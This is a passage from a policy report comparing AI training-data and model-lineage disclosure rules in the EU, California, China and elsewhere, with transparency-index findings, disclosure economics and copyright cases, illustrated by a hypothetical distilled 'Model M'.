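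The rules are less clear when a company distils a small model from its own larger one. The Commission says that distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it reads "model" broadly. But if the small model starts from random weights and has its own large pretraining run, it looks like a new model under the Commission's definition.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new data. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

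The threshold spares thousands of small developers paperwork, which is the Commission's stated purpose. But it also exempts training that uses little computation and can still change a model's behaviour a lot. Suppose M's developer had skipped the continued pretraining and only fine-tuned the base model on the rival's answers, which takes 0.004% as much computation as the original training. The developer would not be a provider and wouldn't have to publish the name of either the base model or the rival.

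Quantized, merged and LoRA-tuned models, the derivative models that are downloaded most, also nearly always fall far below a third. It would make more sense to separate the two duties. It is reasonable to require a full summary only from those who do a lot of training, but anyone who releases a modified model can name the models it came from.

### The open-source exemption and its limits

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the technical file or the document for downstream companies, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there. To qualify, they have to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence has to let people use, change and redistribute the model.

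Exempt providers still have to publish the summary of training content, including both boxes about earlier models. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a provider also loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use under a second licence, or if it collects users' personal data in exchange for access, unless it does so only for security.

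The exemption affects M even if M is a closed commercial product. M's base model is open-weight, and if its licence qualifies, the base model's developer does not have to give anyone a technical file or an explanation of where the data came from. The public summary may then be the only document about the base model that M's developer has a legal right to obtain.

### Enforcement since August 2026

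The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and they may leave gaps in the summary if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, provided they say so and explain why. M came out in 2026, so it gets no such allowance. Its base model may well be older, and if so, the base model's summary that M's summary links to might not exist until August 2027.

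Fines can reach 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before any fine, the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model and order changes.

The AI Office first used these powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia and included questions about how the companies train their models. The recipients included developers that had not published the training-data form, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.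 A company that ignores a request will receive another, and can then be fined for failing to answer.

The AI Office, however, will check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly but won't go through the training data work by work. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission said that it would monitor how well summaries match the template and might revise the template after seeing how it works. It also promised to explore other ways of giving rights holders the information they need, but did not mention earlier models.

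People outside the Commission can help it find omissions. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a general-purpose model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. An engineer who knows which model wrote M's fine-tuning answers could report that the synthetic data box was wrongly left blank, which officials could not tell from the form alone.

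The EU has since amended the AI Act, but not this part. The AI Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which incorporates changes up to 27 July 2026, contains no marked amendments. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to keep their technical file, downstream information and public summary consistent. This is good advice, because regulators could easily begin an inquiry with a teacher model that is named in one document and missing from another.

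### California's 12 categories

California's law deals entirely with datasets. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), or AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, the first deadline was 1 January 2026, and the law covers any system released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, free or paid. Developers must post again before every new release or substantial modification.

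The documentation is a "high-level summary" that covers at least 12 categories:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
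8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and why
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data generation

None of the items on this list covers base models, image encoders or graders. The law defines training to include the fine-tuning, testing and validation that "the developer" does, so M's developer could reasonably argue that someone else is responsible for disclosing the base model's data.

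It is less clear which category covers a teacher model. The twelfth, on synthetic data, requires only a yes or no, though a developer may add why it needed the data. Even a yes is open to dispute, because the law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. That definition fits a hospital that invents realistic patient records better than a company that puts questions to a chatbot. The first category, on data sources, may fit better, because the rival model is arguably the source of the 200,000 answers. One developer might name the model there, while another might write "generated in-house" and believe it had complied.

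California's law covers a much broader range of developers than the EU's. Perkins Coie's *AB 2013* explains that a developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for the public to use, and that a substantial modification is any update that materially changes how the system functions or performs. The statute expressly includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning. It has no compute threshold and no exemption for small companies or open-source models. A developer who had only fine-tuned M on the rival's answers would have no duties in the EU but would still have to post a summary in California.

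The three exemptions cover systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems that operate aircraft in US airspace, and systems for national security, the military or defence that are available only to a federal body.

AB 2013 does not specify a penalty. Lawyers expect it to be enforced through California's general law against unfair business practices (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026, *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*). Under that law, public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation. It is unclear whether one missing web page counts as one violation or many, so the total penalty is hard to predict. xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court.

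### China's filing system

In China, disclosure is part of getting permission to operate. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must apply for this permission through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

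There are two procedures, filing and registration. A company with its own model goes through filing, which the regulator handles nationally. A company whose application uses a model that has already been filed, for example by sending questions to it over the internet, can complete a simpler registration with the local office. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 services completed filing in 2025, bringing the total to 748, and that 435 applications had completed registration. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records totals of 796 filings and 481 registrations by the end of February 2026.

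Live products have to show the model's name and the filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports the same rule from an earlier announcement. This can be useful for a registered application, because a travel app that runs on somebody else's chatbot has to name the model behind it. But the rule covers only the model the product runs on. M's developer modified the weights and would presumably have to file M as its own model, so the product page would give M's name and number but no information about the base model.

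A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, gives more detail. It took effect in November 2025 and supports filing and registration. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in English translation, requires providers to test a random sample from a source before collecting data from it. They can't use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that includes political content as well as pornography. They have to test again after collection, and if they use foreign data, they have to combine it with domestic data in reasonable proportion.

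Providers also need records of where their data came from. For open-source data they need to comply with the licence, for purchased data they need a contract and the seller's supporting evidence, and for users' own messages they should have records of consent. Data that the provider gathered or produced itself needs collection records. An assessor is supposed to pick at least 1,000 of these self-collected items at random and look for timestamps and source information. The rival's answers would presumably fall into this group, so an assessor might see that a closed model had written them. The assessor also checks whether any of 100 of these items came from a source that had expressly forbidden collection. The standard's examples are websites that block crawlers and people who refuse to share their data, but it doesn't specify whether a chatbot's terms of service count.

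The standard is much weaker on base models. Providers "should" disclose which foundation model they use, on the home page or somewhere equally visible. In Chinese standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" marks a requirement, and the appendix on assessment also makes this item optional. Providers must give users "summary information on the models, algorithms, and other components" in the service. M's developer could probably satisfy this requirement with a sentence about a large language model and an image encoder, without naming the source of either.

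An earlier technical document, from February 2024, required anyone offering a service based on a third party's foundation model to use one that had already been filed. The 2025 standard, which grew out of that document, has no such clause. The old rule would have been awkward for M, whose base model comes from a company abroad that may never have filed anything in China. The new standard instead requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and fix any they find, wherever the weights came from. These inspections help with the bank's worry about an inherited backdoor, though they can miss one.

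The standard's force is uncertain. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, but it matters in practice because of its role in filing. The translation's editors, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt whether China can enforce the stricter parts because its AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. The Interim Measures themselves allow regulators to issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service.

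### Other countries and proposals

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when a product relies on generative AI. Operators of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring, must also be able to outline what data trained them, as far as technically feasible. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act relies on cooperation and has no fines.

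In 2025 the UK's House of Lords voted repeatedly to make developers reveal which copyrighted works they had trained on, but the government resisted, and the Data (Use and Access) Act as passed only obliged ministers to report on the subject. In India, a government committee proposed in December 2025 that developers should be allowed to train on works they could lawfully access if they paid royalties. The TRAIN Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2025, would let copyright holders use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had trained on their work.

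These laws and proposals, too, are about data and copyright, so a developer could comply with all of them without disclosing what its base model was.

### Model M under three sets of rules

Suppose M's developer sells M as a closed product in the EU, California and mainland China, and discloses only what each jurisdiction requires. For the table, suppose also that the base model, the rival and the grader are all general-purpose models on the EU market.

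| Part of M's lineage | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Public: name, version and a link to its summary if one exists | Not required | Disclosure recommended; users must get only a summary of the models used |
| Base model's own data and teachers | Only through that link | Not required | Not required |
| Developer's own text | Public: types of content, main websites and dates; regulators can request more | Public: sources or owners, dates, copyright status and the other categories | Assessors can inspect source records; nothing public |
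| Rival's 200,000 answers | Public: the rival's name, but no quantity | Public: probably "yes" to synthetic data; the rival's name is arguable | Assessors can inspect source records; nothing public |
| Grader | Public: probably its name | Not required | Not required |
| Image encoder | Probably not required by name | Not required | At most a mention in the summary for users |
| Compute | Regulators, on request | Not required | Not required |

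A bank that wants to know whether a newly discovered backdoor affects M can find the base model's name only in the EU summary. A bank in Shanghai or San Francisco could read the summary on a public website, but it exists only because M is sold in Europe. The rival's owner is in a similar position. In California it would learn at most that M's developer had used synthetic data, unless the developer chose to treat the rival as a source. A novelist would learn slightly more in California than the bank would, because the developer has to say who owns its datasets and whether they include copyrighted work, but neither answer reveals whether a particular book was included.

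The EU column also depends on that 40%. If M's developer had stopped its continued pretraining at 3 × 10²³ operations, or 30% of the original, the column would be empty. California would still require a summary of the added data, and China would still require M's own name and filing number on the product page. But no law in the three jurisdictions would clearly require the developer to tell the public which model it had started from.

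## What developers have disclosed so far

Developers disclose a fair amount about how people may use their models and much less about what went into them. The evidence comes from an annual index of companies, an audit of model families and two reviews of the EU's public summaries. All four measure what developers have said without testing whether it is true.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

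Researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on their openness since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models. Of these, 34 concern inputs such as data and computation, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release. On average, companies earned 27% of the points for inputs and 49% for use.

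The average score was about 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second with 72, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs came third with 66. xAI and the image generator Midjourney came last with 14 each.

Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information. Two members of the team scored every answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average. This method favours companies that take part. Those that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Secretive companies are probably less willing to write a report, but writing one also lets a company reveal things that outsiders could not have found.

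The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. This exaggerates the decline, because the researchers replaced 55 of the questions, left only nine unchanged, made some of the others stricter and added companies that scored badly. But some of the decline is real. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse, and some stopped answering questions they had answered before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations and 1.2 trillion tokens to train its flagship model, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed the equivalent information about its 2025 flagship.

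Two of the 100 questions bear directly on lineage. One of them, "Model dependencies", is about which models a company built its flagship from, and by what method. Seven companies earned this point: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI did not. A company also earns the point by stating that its model has no parent model, so not all seven necessarily named one. This rule is sensible because a clear "none" lets a bank stop looking for inherited flaws.

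The "Synthetic data sources" question is one of 12 on how companies acquire data. To earn the point, a company must name its five largest sources of machine-generated training data. IBM earned all 12 points, including this one. AI21 Labs earned 11, so it probably earned this one too. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none. The other eight companies earned between one and seven, so they may or may not have earned this one. Model M's developer would have to name the closed rival to earn the point, unless five other sources each supplied more data.

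Some companies at least say when they are withholding information. Amazon said it does not publicly disclose the answers to 33 of the questions, Google said the same for 30, and Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27. The index also gives credit to a company that lacks a piece of information but names the supplier that has it. A good lineage statement would make a similar distinction between "withheld" and "unknown" information.

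The table compares groups of companies, with averages calculated from the scores that Wan and colleagues report.

| Group | Average score | Earned the point for model dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight flagship | 50 | 5 of 5 |
| Closed flagship | 35 | 2 of 8 |
| US companies | 43 | 4 of 9 |
| Chinese companies | 29 | 2 of 2 |
| Sell mainly to businesses | 68 | 3 of 4 |
| Sell mainly to consumers | 23 | 1 of 2 |
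| Sell to both | 30 | 3 of 7 |
| Signed the EU's Code of Practice, at least in part | 45 | 3 of 8 |
| Did not sign | 34 | 4 of 5 |

IBM accounts for much of the apparent advantage of open-weight developers. Without IBM, their average drops to 39, only four points above the average for closed developers. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, probably the best-known open-weight developers, average 30.

The overall scores are also a poor guide to lineage. US companies outscore Chinese ones, but companies outside the US lose ground mostly on questions about use after release, and both Chinese companies earned the point for model dependencies when most US companies did not. The likely reason is that Alibaba and DeepSeek release their weights, as every open-weight developer in the index earned this point. Similarly, signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have higher scores than other companies but were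 less likely to earn the point. (The Code appeared in July 2025, too late to have had much effect on these results.)

The largest gap is between companies that sell to businesses and the rest. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on the risks of any model they build into a product. This is plausible and fits the example of the bank that wants to know what M inherited. But only four companies are in the group, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39 and did not earn the point for model dependencies.

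### What happens from one release to the next

The index covers only companies, and only one model from each, so it leaves out non-profit developers such as the makers of OLMo and can't follow a family of models over time. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) includes non-profits and follows model families across releases. It applies 24 of the index's questions to 41 releases from 17 families, using documents available by the end of August 2026. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and both researchers checked every one against the sources.

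The average score was 8.90 out of 24. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19, and the 14 fully open ones, whose developers also share training code and data, averaged 16.07. The highest open-weight score was 10, and the lowest fully open score was 14. The comparison is partly circular, as Islam and Zaman acknowledge, because sharing code and data both puts a release in the fully open group and earns it points.

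Eight of the 27 open-weight releases and nine of the 14 fully open ones earned the point for model dependencies. The other five fully open releases came with no clear statement of whether they descend from another model, even though their training data and code are available to anyone. Some of their developers probably started from random weights and didn't think to say so, though a statement to that effect would have earned the point.

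The audit covers only pretraining, including continued pretraining. M's developer could earn the point by naming the base model and explaining how it changed that model, without mentioning the 200,000 answers from the closed rival or the model that graded M's own answers. The results are therefore little evidence of how openly developers discuss distillation during fine-tuning.

Ten of the families had more than one release, which allowed 24 comparisons between consecutive releases. Scores fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. In total, developers lost 38 points and gained 28. DeepSeek fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. Llama fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8, but Meta didn't restore the same information. For Llama 1, Meta named seven sources and the share of the data that came from each, including 4.5% from books. For Llama 3.1, it gave only broad categories, such as 50%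 general knowledge and 17% code, which don't show whether the data included books.

A level score can also hide a loss. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but they differ on six questions.

| Question | OLMo 2 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the web crawler and how sites can opt out | No | Yes |
| Mix of subject areas in the data | No | Yes |
| Type and amount of hardware | No | Yes |
| Computation used in training | Yes | No |
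| Who supplied the computing | Yes | No |
| Model dependencies | Yes | No |
| The other 18 questions | 14 points | 14 points |
| Total | 17 | 17 |

For someone tracing lineage, OLMo 3's documents are worse than OLMo 2's, and the total gives no hint of it.

This is less common than the example might suggest. In the other six comparisons where the total score stayed level, no answer changed. Two of the six rising scores hid a loss. Microsoft's Phi 3, for example, scored four points more overall than Phi 1.5 but lost the point for model dependencies. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost the same point, but its total also fell. Only three releases lost this point, and in two of them the total score would not have revealed the loss.

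A developer could lose several points by omitting one sentence, without withdrawing anything, because Islam and Zaman counted earlier documents only if the newer release explicitly said that they still applied. Newer releases have also had less time to accumulate documents. The researchers sensibly recommend that each release state which earlier descriptions still hold. This would serve the same purpose as the "unchanged since last release" field in Model M's lineage statement.

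The questions are also strict. Meta stated that pretraining Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations but earned no point for it, because it didn't explain how it had measured or estimated the figure. The figure alone would have been enough for a regulator who only wanted to know whether the model was above 10²⁵ operations.

### The first public summaries in the EU

In August 2025, the EU began requiring developers to publish a summary of training content on an official form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a digital policy organisation, noted that December that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major models since then without publishing a proper summary. Each had instead included a short passage about training data in its other documentation.

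The three passages are similar. OpenAI's, for GPT-5, lists public internet data, data from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate". It doesn't explicitly mention data written by AI. Google's, for Gemini 3, includes "AI-generated synthetic data", and Mistral's, for Mistral Large 3, mentions "data generated synthetically internally". The word "internally" suggests that Mistral used its own models, but neither company names the models that generated its data. If M's developer wrote a passage like Google's, the phrase "AI-generated synthetic data" would cover all 200,000 of the rival's answers.

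A month later, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), researchers from Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla, tried to find every public summary. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, they report finding four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that wasn't labelled as a public summary. They looked specifically for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none.

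The five documents were graded with 242 checks. Each check tests one quality, such as clarity or completeness, and counts for more if the information is important. Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 got a B+ for both. Bria 3.2, an image generator, got a B+ for transparency and an A for usefulness, and the Polish model Bielik got a B+ and a C+. The document for Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D and an F. It left out whole sections, and its answer to a question about the use of public data was that Microsoft follows the law on personal information.

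The grades, like the index's totals, are a poor guide to lineage. SmolLM3's summary indicates that Hugging Face modified an earlier model to make it but gives no details of that model. The researchers deducted no points for this, because they thought the earlier model might predate the rules and were unsure what the law required. The summary also omits the box for teacher models that are on the market and gives the information in the box for models that aren't. It scored zero for usefulness in that section but got a B+ overall. Bielik's summary got a lower grade for usefulness but identifies the model as a fine-tuned version of Mistral, which would be more useful to a bank tracing a backdoor.

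Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that the leading developers had still not published a completed form by March 2026. They argue that if small teams can complete it, rich companies can too. Rich companies can do the paperwork, but small open developers, like OLMo's, have much less to lose by disclosing. The Swiss AI Initiative, for example, already shares the training data for Apertus, so its summary revealed little that was new.

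All these searches took place before August 2026, so they show what companies did when nobody could enforce the law. Some companies still had not published the form when the AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month.

### Statements under California's law

It is harder to tell how well developers have complied with California's AB 2013, because the law sets no standard format for their answers. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that the law also assigns no particular agency to check them. California's earlier rules on privacy disclosures had no standard format either, and critics called the results "functionally useless".

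Google's passage about Gemini 3 suggests how far a typical model card would meet the law's requirements. Google published it before the deadline and for a different purpose, so it isn't evidence of how Google complied. The passage clearly covers some of the law's 12 categories, such as whether the developer licensed any data and whether it used synthetic data. It partly covers the category on sources, listing types of source without naming any. But it omits the number of data points, when Google collected them and whether they included copyrighted work. A developer would have to add several facts to comply, but it wouldn't have to name any earlier models.

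### Three fallacies about disclosure

Shen and colleagues argue that data transparency laws rest on three fallacies: that the facts lawmakers ask for will serve their intended purpose, that developers will provide those facts accurately, and that people will change their behaviour as a result. They call the corresponding problems the specification gap, the enforcement gap and the impact gap.

The EU's summaries have a specification gap. A novelist can't learn from one whether a particular book was in the training data, even if the summary scores perfectly on all 242 of the Dublin researchers' checks. Bria's summary earned an A for usefulness partly because Bria says it trained only on licensed data, and the form requires very little information about licensed data.

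The specification gap is much narrower for lineage, because a bank worried about an inherited backdoor mainly needs the base model's name and version, and the EU's form has fields for both. Even when a list of data sources doesn't directly answer an author's question, it can help journalists and researchers work out what to ask next. The gap is therefore a good reason to add a lookup service, but a weak argument against requiring developers to name their base models.

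Shen and colleagues compare enforcing AI disclosure with enforcing food labels, which inspired many of the proposals for AI. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both it and the Department of Agriculture later gave up random testing. Training data is even harder to check, because a model can learn from a text without ever repeating it, and few government agencies have the expertise to check it.

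The first year of the EU's rules supports this argument, at least on publication. When developers faced no fines, a few small ones published summaries and the largest ones didn't. It is too early to tell whether the threat of fines will change that. But some companies, such as IBM with its score of 95, disclose a great deal without any legal threat, presumably because their customers want it.

Better compliance wouldn't ensure accuracy, because a developer could fill in every box with false information and still do well on any of these measures. But false claims about lineage may be easier to catch than false claims about data, because competitors have a reason to look for them. Shen and colleagues give the example of POM Wonderful, a juice company that sued Coca-Cola over its claims about pomegranate juice. The owner of M's closed rival would have a similar motive if M's developer denied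 having used the rival's answers. The owner could prepare by watermarking its model's text, which means hiding a statistical pattern in it that a later test might detect.

The impact gap concerns what happens after publication. For disclosure to have an effect, readers have to understand it and have a better option, and their choices have to put pressure on developers. Shen and colleagues doubt this will happen if nearly every large model is trained on the same web pages. They also warn that developers may comply unhelpfully, for example by listing thousands of sources in no useful order. When US law required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because declaring too much was less risky for companies than declaring too little.

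Publishing the index's scores seems to influence some companies, since IBM and Writer both improved markedly between 2024 and 2025. But the number of companies willing to write a report fell from 14 to seven over the same period, and Meta's score halved. These are changes in what companies disclose, and none of the studies shows that a disclosure led a developer to change how it trains its models or a customer to choose a different developer.

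Disclosing lineage, though, can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change developers' behavior. If the bank knows M's base model, it can test M for a newly discovered backdoor or stop using M, whatever M's developer does. An author, by contrast, gains little from learning that their book was in the training data unless the law also gives them some claim to payment or removal.

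## Copyright claims, trade secrets and the economics of silence

Most of the developers in the previous section did not disclose what went into their models, even though some of their customers wanted to know. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a well-known economic argument that such silence should not last. Sellers with good news will share it, so buyers will assume that a silent seller has bad news, and eventually all but the worst sellers will disclose. The argument depends on disclosure costing nothing, but disclosure can cost AI developers a great deal, mainly through copyright lawsuits and lost trade secrets.

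### Why silence should unravel, and why it often doesn't

Suppose buyers care about the quality of each developer's model but can't see it. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A developer can prove its model's quality for free or stay silent, but it can't lie. If every developer stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 0.5, so every developer with a model above 0.5 would do better to disclose. The rest would average 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 would disclose too. Economists call this process unravelling, and it would continue until only the worst possible model remained undisclosed.

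The pressure to disclose depends on wary buyers. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a salesman whose chart shows how little one furnace would cost over its lifetime. A wary customer would wonder why the chart leaves out, say, how often the furnace breaks down.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure stops the unravelling partway. As Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, explains, a company then discloses anything above some threshold and withholds anything below it. Call the threshold t and the cost c. Silent developers have qualities between 0 and t, so buyers pay them the average, t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

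t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If disclosure costs 0.2, the threshold is 0.4 and the 40% of developers with the lowest quality stay silent. A developer with a quality of 0.3 would get 0.1 by disclosing and 0.2 by staying silent. If disclosure costs 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information that would not affect their company's future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders can't tell whether a company has anything to report. Suppose disclosure is free again, but a share q of developers have no records and couldn't disclose if they wanted to. Buyers who meet a silent developer will pay the average for everyone who might be silent, and that average sets the threshold:

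t = [q × ½ + (1 − q) × t × t/2] / [q + (1 − q) × t]

The threshold simplifies to t = √q / (1 + √q), where q is the share of developers with no records. If a quarter of developers have no records, the threshold is one third. Half of all developers then stay silent, and half of the silent ones know the answer. If only 4% had no records, the threshold would fall to one sixth. This is a good reason to require developers to keep records and to label gaps "unknown" or "withheld", although a developer could falsely write "unknown" if nobody can inspect its files.

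Buyers may also be less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. In a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) found that people who received no information tended to think the withheld information was better than it was, so staying silent benefited the other party more than the theory predicts.

### Which assumptions fit AI developers

Dye's explanation hardly applies to the name of M's base model, because everyone can assume that M's developer knows what it downloaded. It applies much better to the origins of an old dataset that has passed through several owners. The assumption that companies can't lie fits neither case well. Customers mostly have to take a lineage statement on trust, and an honest developer gains little from a statement that a dishonest rival could copy.

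It is also unclear how many buyers reward openness. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is suing California over AB 2013, the training data law. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argues that consumers care about how well a model performs and have little use for details of its data. An opposing brief from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) lists people who do care, including financial advisers with duties to their clients and purchasing managers in regulated industries. Both could be right about different customers, which would fit the higher transparency scores of companies that sell to businesses. M's developer would have more reason to disclose if it sold to banks than if it ran a free chat app.

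The theory fits the costs of disclosure least well, because they depend on what the developer has to hide. A developer that trained on pirated books could face a huge legal bill if it said so, while one that licensed all its data would face almost none. If copyright were the only cost, customers could reasonably treat silence as a bad sign. But trade secrecy matters most to the developer with the best data, so a company with excellent data can also have reason to stay silent. Customers can't tell these reasons apart when a developer leaves a field blank, which weakens the pressure on all developers to disclose.

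### How a named dataset becomes evidence

In the US, an author who sues a developer must make a plausible claim of copying before the court will order the developer to hand over its files, and the name of a training dataset can be enough to support one. Meta's February 2023 paper on the first Llama model listed Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books, among the model's training data. Several authors whose work was in Books3 sued Meta that July, citing the paper. For later models, Meta disclosed only broad categories of data. The lawsuit may not have been the only reason, but a company lawyer would probably have advised against naming datasets again.

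*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how much a developer's liability can depend on where it got its training data. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that fair use, the US exception that allows some copying without permission, covered both training on books and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. But he held that it didn't cover the millions of pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion.

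The ruling treated two copies of the same novel differently because one came from a shop and the other from a pirate site. The source of the data is therefore the entry that matters most in court, and it is also the first item on California's list.

Staying silent about its training data gave Anthropic only limited protection. The writers who sued first complained about Books3, which Anthropic had used as part of a well-known public dataset. The much larger downloads, from two pirate libraries, came to light during the litigation and became the basis of the settlement. So withholding a dataset's name makes it harder to start a lawsuit, but it may not help much once one is under way.

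Bringing a claim can be difficult, though. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the dismissal of anonymous programmers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft over code from GitHub. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not given clear enough notice that they wanted to pursue a theory about what went into the AI. Better disclosure might not have saved the case, since the fault was in how they presented it. But claimants who know a model's sources from the start can draft a more precise complaint.

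Partial disclosure is also risky, because claimants can attack an incomplete list. In another case that month, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that a federal judge told Meta's lawyer the likelihood of there being only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". A developer that publishes nothing has no such list to defend.

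US courts have not settled whether training itself is lawful. Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, Meta, in the Llama case, but largely because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He suggested that training without permission would often be illegal. Earlier that year, a judge in Delaware had rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which used Thomson Reuters' material to build a legal search tool. In June 2026 the 13 authors suing Meta cited such divergent rulings when they asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. A developer deciding today whether to name a dataset can't know whether naming it would help prove infringement.

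Perault suspects that rules requiring developers to disclose which copyrighted works they trained on are really meant to influence these lawsuits. That may be true of some supporters, but it is a weak objection. Disclosure does limited harm to a developer that trained lawfully, and an author whose work was used unlawfully has a legitimate reason to want it.

### The same disclosure in the EU and Japan

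Instead of an open-ended fair use test, the EU has a specific exception for text and data mining. Its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy works they can lawfully access for this purpose, unless the rights holder has opted out. For online material, the opt-out should be machine-readable. Lawyers still disagree about whether the exception covers all the copying involved in generative AI and what counts as a valid opt-out. Collection dates, which reveal little elsewhere, can be important evidence in the EU. If a newspaper opted out in 2024 and M's developer discloses that it collected data from the newspaper's website in 2025, the newspaper has most of what it needs to complain.

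Japan is more permissive. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed people to use works for data analysis and other purposes that don't involve enjoying what the works express. Rights holders can't simply opt out. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, such as when someone copies a database that the owner sells for data analysis. Government guidance from 2024 warns that developers who knowingly collect from pirate sites could be held responsible for what their models produce. Disclosing a pirate library as a training source could therefore still cause a developer legal trouble in Japan, although disclosing an ordinary website would prove very little in court.

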